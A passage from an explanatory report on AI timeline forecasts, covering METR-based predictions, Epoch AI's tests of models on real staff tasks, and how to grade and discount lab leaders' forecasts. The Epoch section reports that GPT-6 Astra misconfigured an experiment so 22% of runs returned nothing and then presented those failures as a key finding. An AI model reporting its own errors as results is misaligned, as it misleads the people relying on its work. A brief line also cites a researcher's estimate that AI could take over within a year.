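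Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They arrived at the 2027 date in several ways. Simple extrapolations of AI's research skill, its effect on staff productivity and the share of Anthropic's tasks it had automated gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's finding, which gave a median of February 2027. That last date deserves the least weight because the old model had just been seriously wrong, and they could not say with confidence why.

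The simple extrapolations are more robust, but they also depend on one company's recent progress. If the total acceleration is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, the same conversion gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later made two objections to the update. First, METR measured how far AI had automated AI research, so its study contains no evidence that an AI excelling at AI research would soon master every other field. People with long timelines usually doubt that step because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Second, Tadepalli thought Anthropic might have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. If so, AI's contribution was smaller, and progress could slow when the supply of chips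 slows.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a test of whether models with high benchmark scores can do the jobs of Epoch AI's staff. In February 2026, researcher Anson Ho tried models on three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The models failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger test in October. The researchers gave six models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

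Some of the failures would worry anyone planning to let AI run a research programme. GPT-6 Astra carried out a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to follow, but still put too much information into its own.

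In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

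A model that meets 82% of criteria on average can still produce work that almost always needs repair, because each criterion is another chance to fail, like each step in a long task. With ten independent criteria, a model that meets each one 82% of the time will meet all ten only 14% of the time, while a model that meets each one 95% of the time will meet all ten 60% of the time. A manager might therefore see little benefit from several years of improvement and then a large benefit within a year.

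Epoch's result is a little less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, AI will always fail at the ones that remain. Scores are also rising quickly. The leading Claude model's score rose 17 points in about a month, if Hong graded both rounds the same way.

AI scores on freelance work are also low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, to a standard a paying client would accept. When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

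These results help explain why people who predicted fast progress on benchmarks have done better than people who predicted fast economic change. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, whereas one commentator on X said in 2025 that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. The economic measures most directly tied to the models, such as revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI's help, have grown faster than forecasters expected. That share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, when most of the panel had expected 4%. But customers can pay for a model and use it every day without yet producing much more.

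### Why the score is uncertain

Whether a forecast counts as correct depends heavily on its wording. AI Forecast Ledger scores Altman's claim that agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss. In June of that year he wrote only that agents would do real cognitive work, which a judge could reasonably count as a hit, so sceptics and OpenAI can each quote the version that supports their view.

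Scoring every prediction as a hit or a miss also hides the size of the error. Amodei's prediction counts as a miss, and so does that of the researchers who expected AI to solve a great mathematics problem in 2054. A minister who planned around Amodei's date would have been early, perhaps by a year or two, but one who planned around the researchers' date would have been unprepared when the result came 28 years sooner.

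People also remember selectively. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. These are fair examples of overconfidence by leading scientists, but the archive includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so nobody can use it to work out how often such predictions come true. AI Forecast Ledger also records successes, but it covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its 20% success rate is based on only five settled forecasts, and is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%.

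Forecasters often grade themselves. OpenAI decided that it had met its own goal for an automated intern. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and helped to write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reviews a survey that partly tracks the worldview behind that scenario. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey's organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 35%, when US government testers had already measured 45%. Some forecasts may have looked too slow only because they started from old data.

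The predictions are not independent. A forecaster who assumed that progress would return to its pre-2024 pace would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, all because of that one assumption. The new forecasts also share a source. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several people changed their dates after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

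The record also covers less than two years, and AI improved unusually fast in that time. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate in such a period. If chips, money or ideas run short in 2027, their forecasts will prove too optimistic, and the superforecasters' caution will look better.

### How large a discount the record supports

Todd's rule in effect multiplies a lab leader's predicted wait by a number between one and three. In March 2025, the later end of Anthropic's forecast was about two years away, so the rule puts powerful AI between March 2027 and March 2031. The grades for *AI 2027* suggest a smaller correction. If AI progresses at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace, the wait is 1.1 to 1.5 times as long, and the later end of Anthropic's forecast moves to between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

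But Todd drew his rule from predictions about the next few months. Lab leaders might be late by up to a year however far ahead they predict, rather than by a multiple of the wait. OpenAI's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 was 29 months away when Altman announced it. Tripling that wait moves the date to January 2033, while adding a year moves it only to March 2029. Nobody can yet tell which version is better, because very few of the leaders' longer forecasts have come due.

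The discount should also depend on what the leader is predicting. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, the record supports little or no discount. For open-ended research and office work, Epoch's tests are a good reason to use the upper half of Todd's range. Predictions about jobs and economic growth need an even larger discount, because they depend on how quickly employers change as well as on what AI can do. An official who relies on surveys of experts or superforecasters should instead move the dates in those surveys for AI's abilities earlier.

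A cautious official could turn this into a probability by treating every date from March 2027 to March 2031 as equally likely, while keeping a 30% chance that powerful AI will not arrive in that period. The chance that it arrives is then about 14% by the end of 2027, 32% by the end of 2028 and 49% by the end of 2029. The 30% is a judgement, and the record is too short to test it. If the official raises it to 60%, the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2029 is still 28%.
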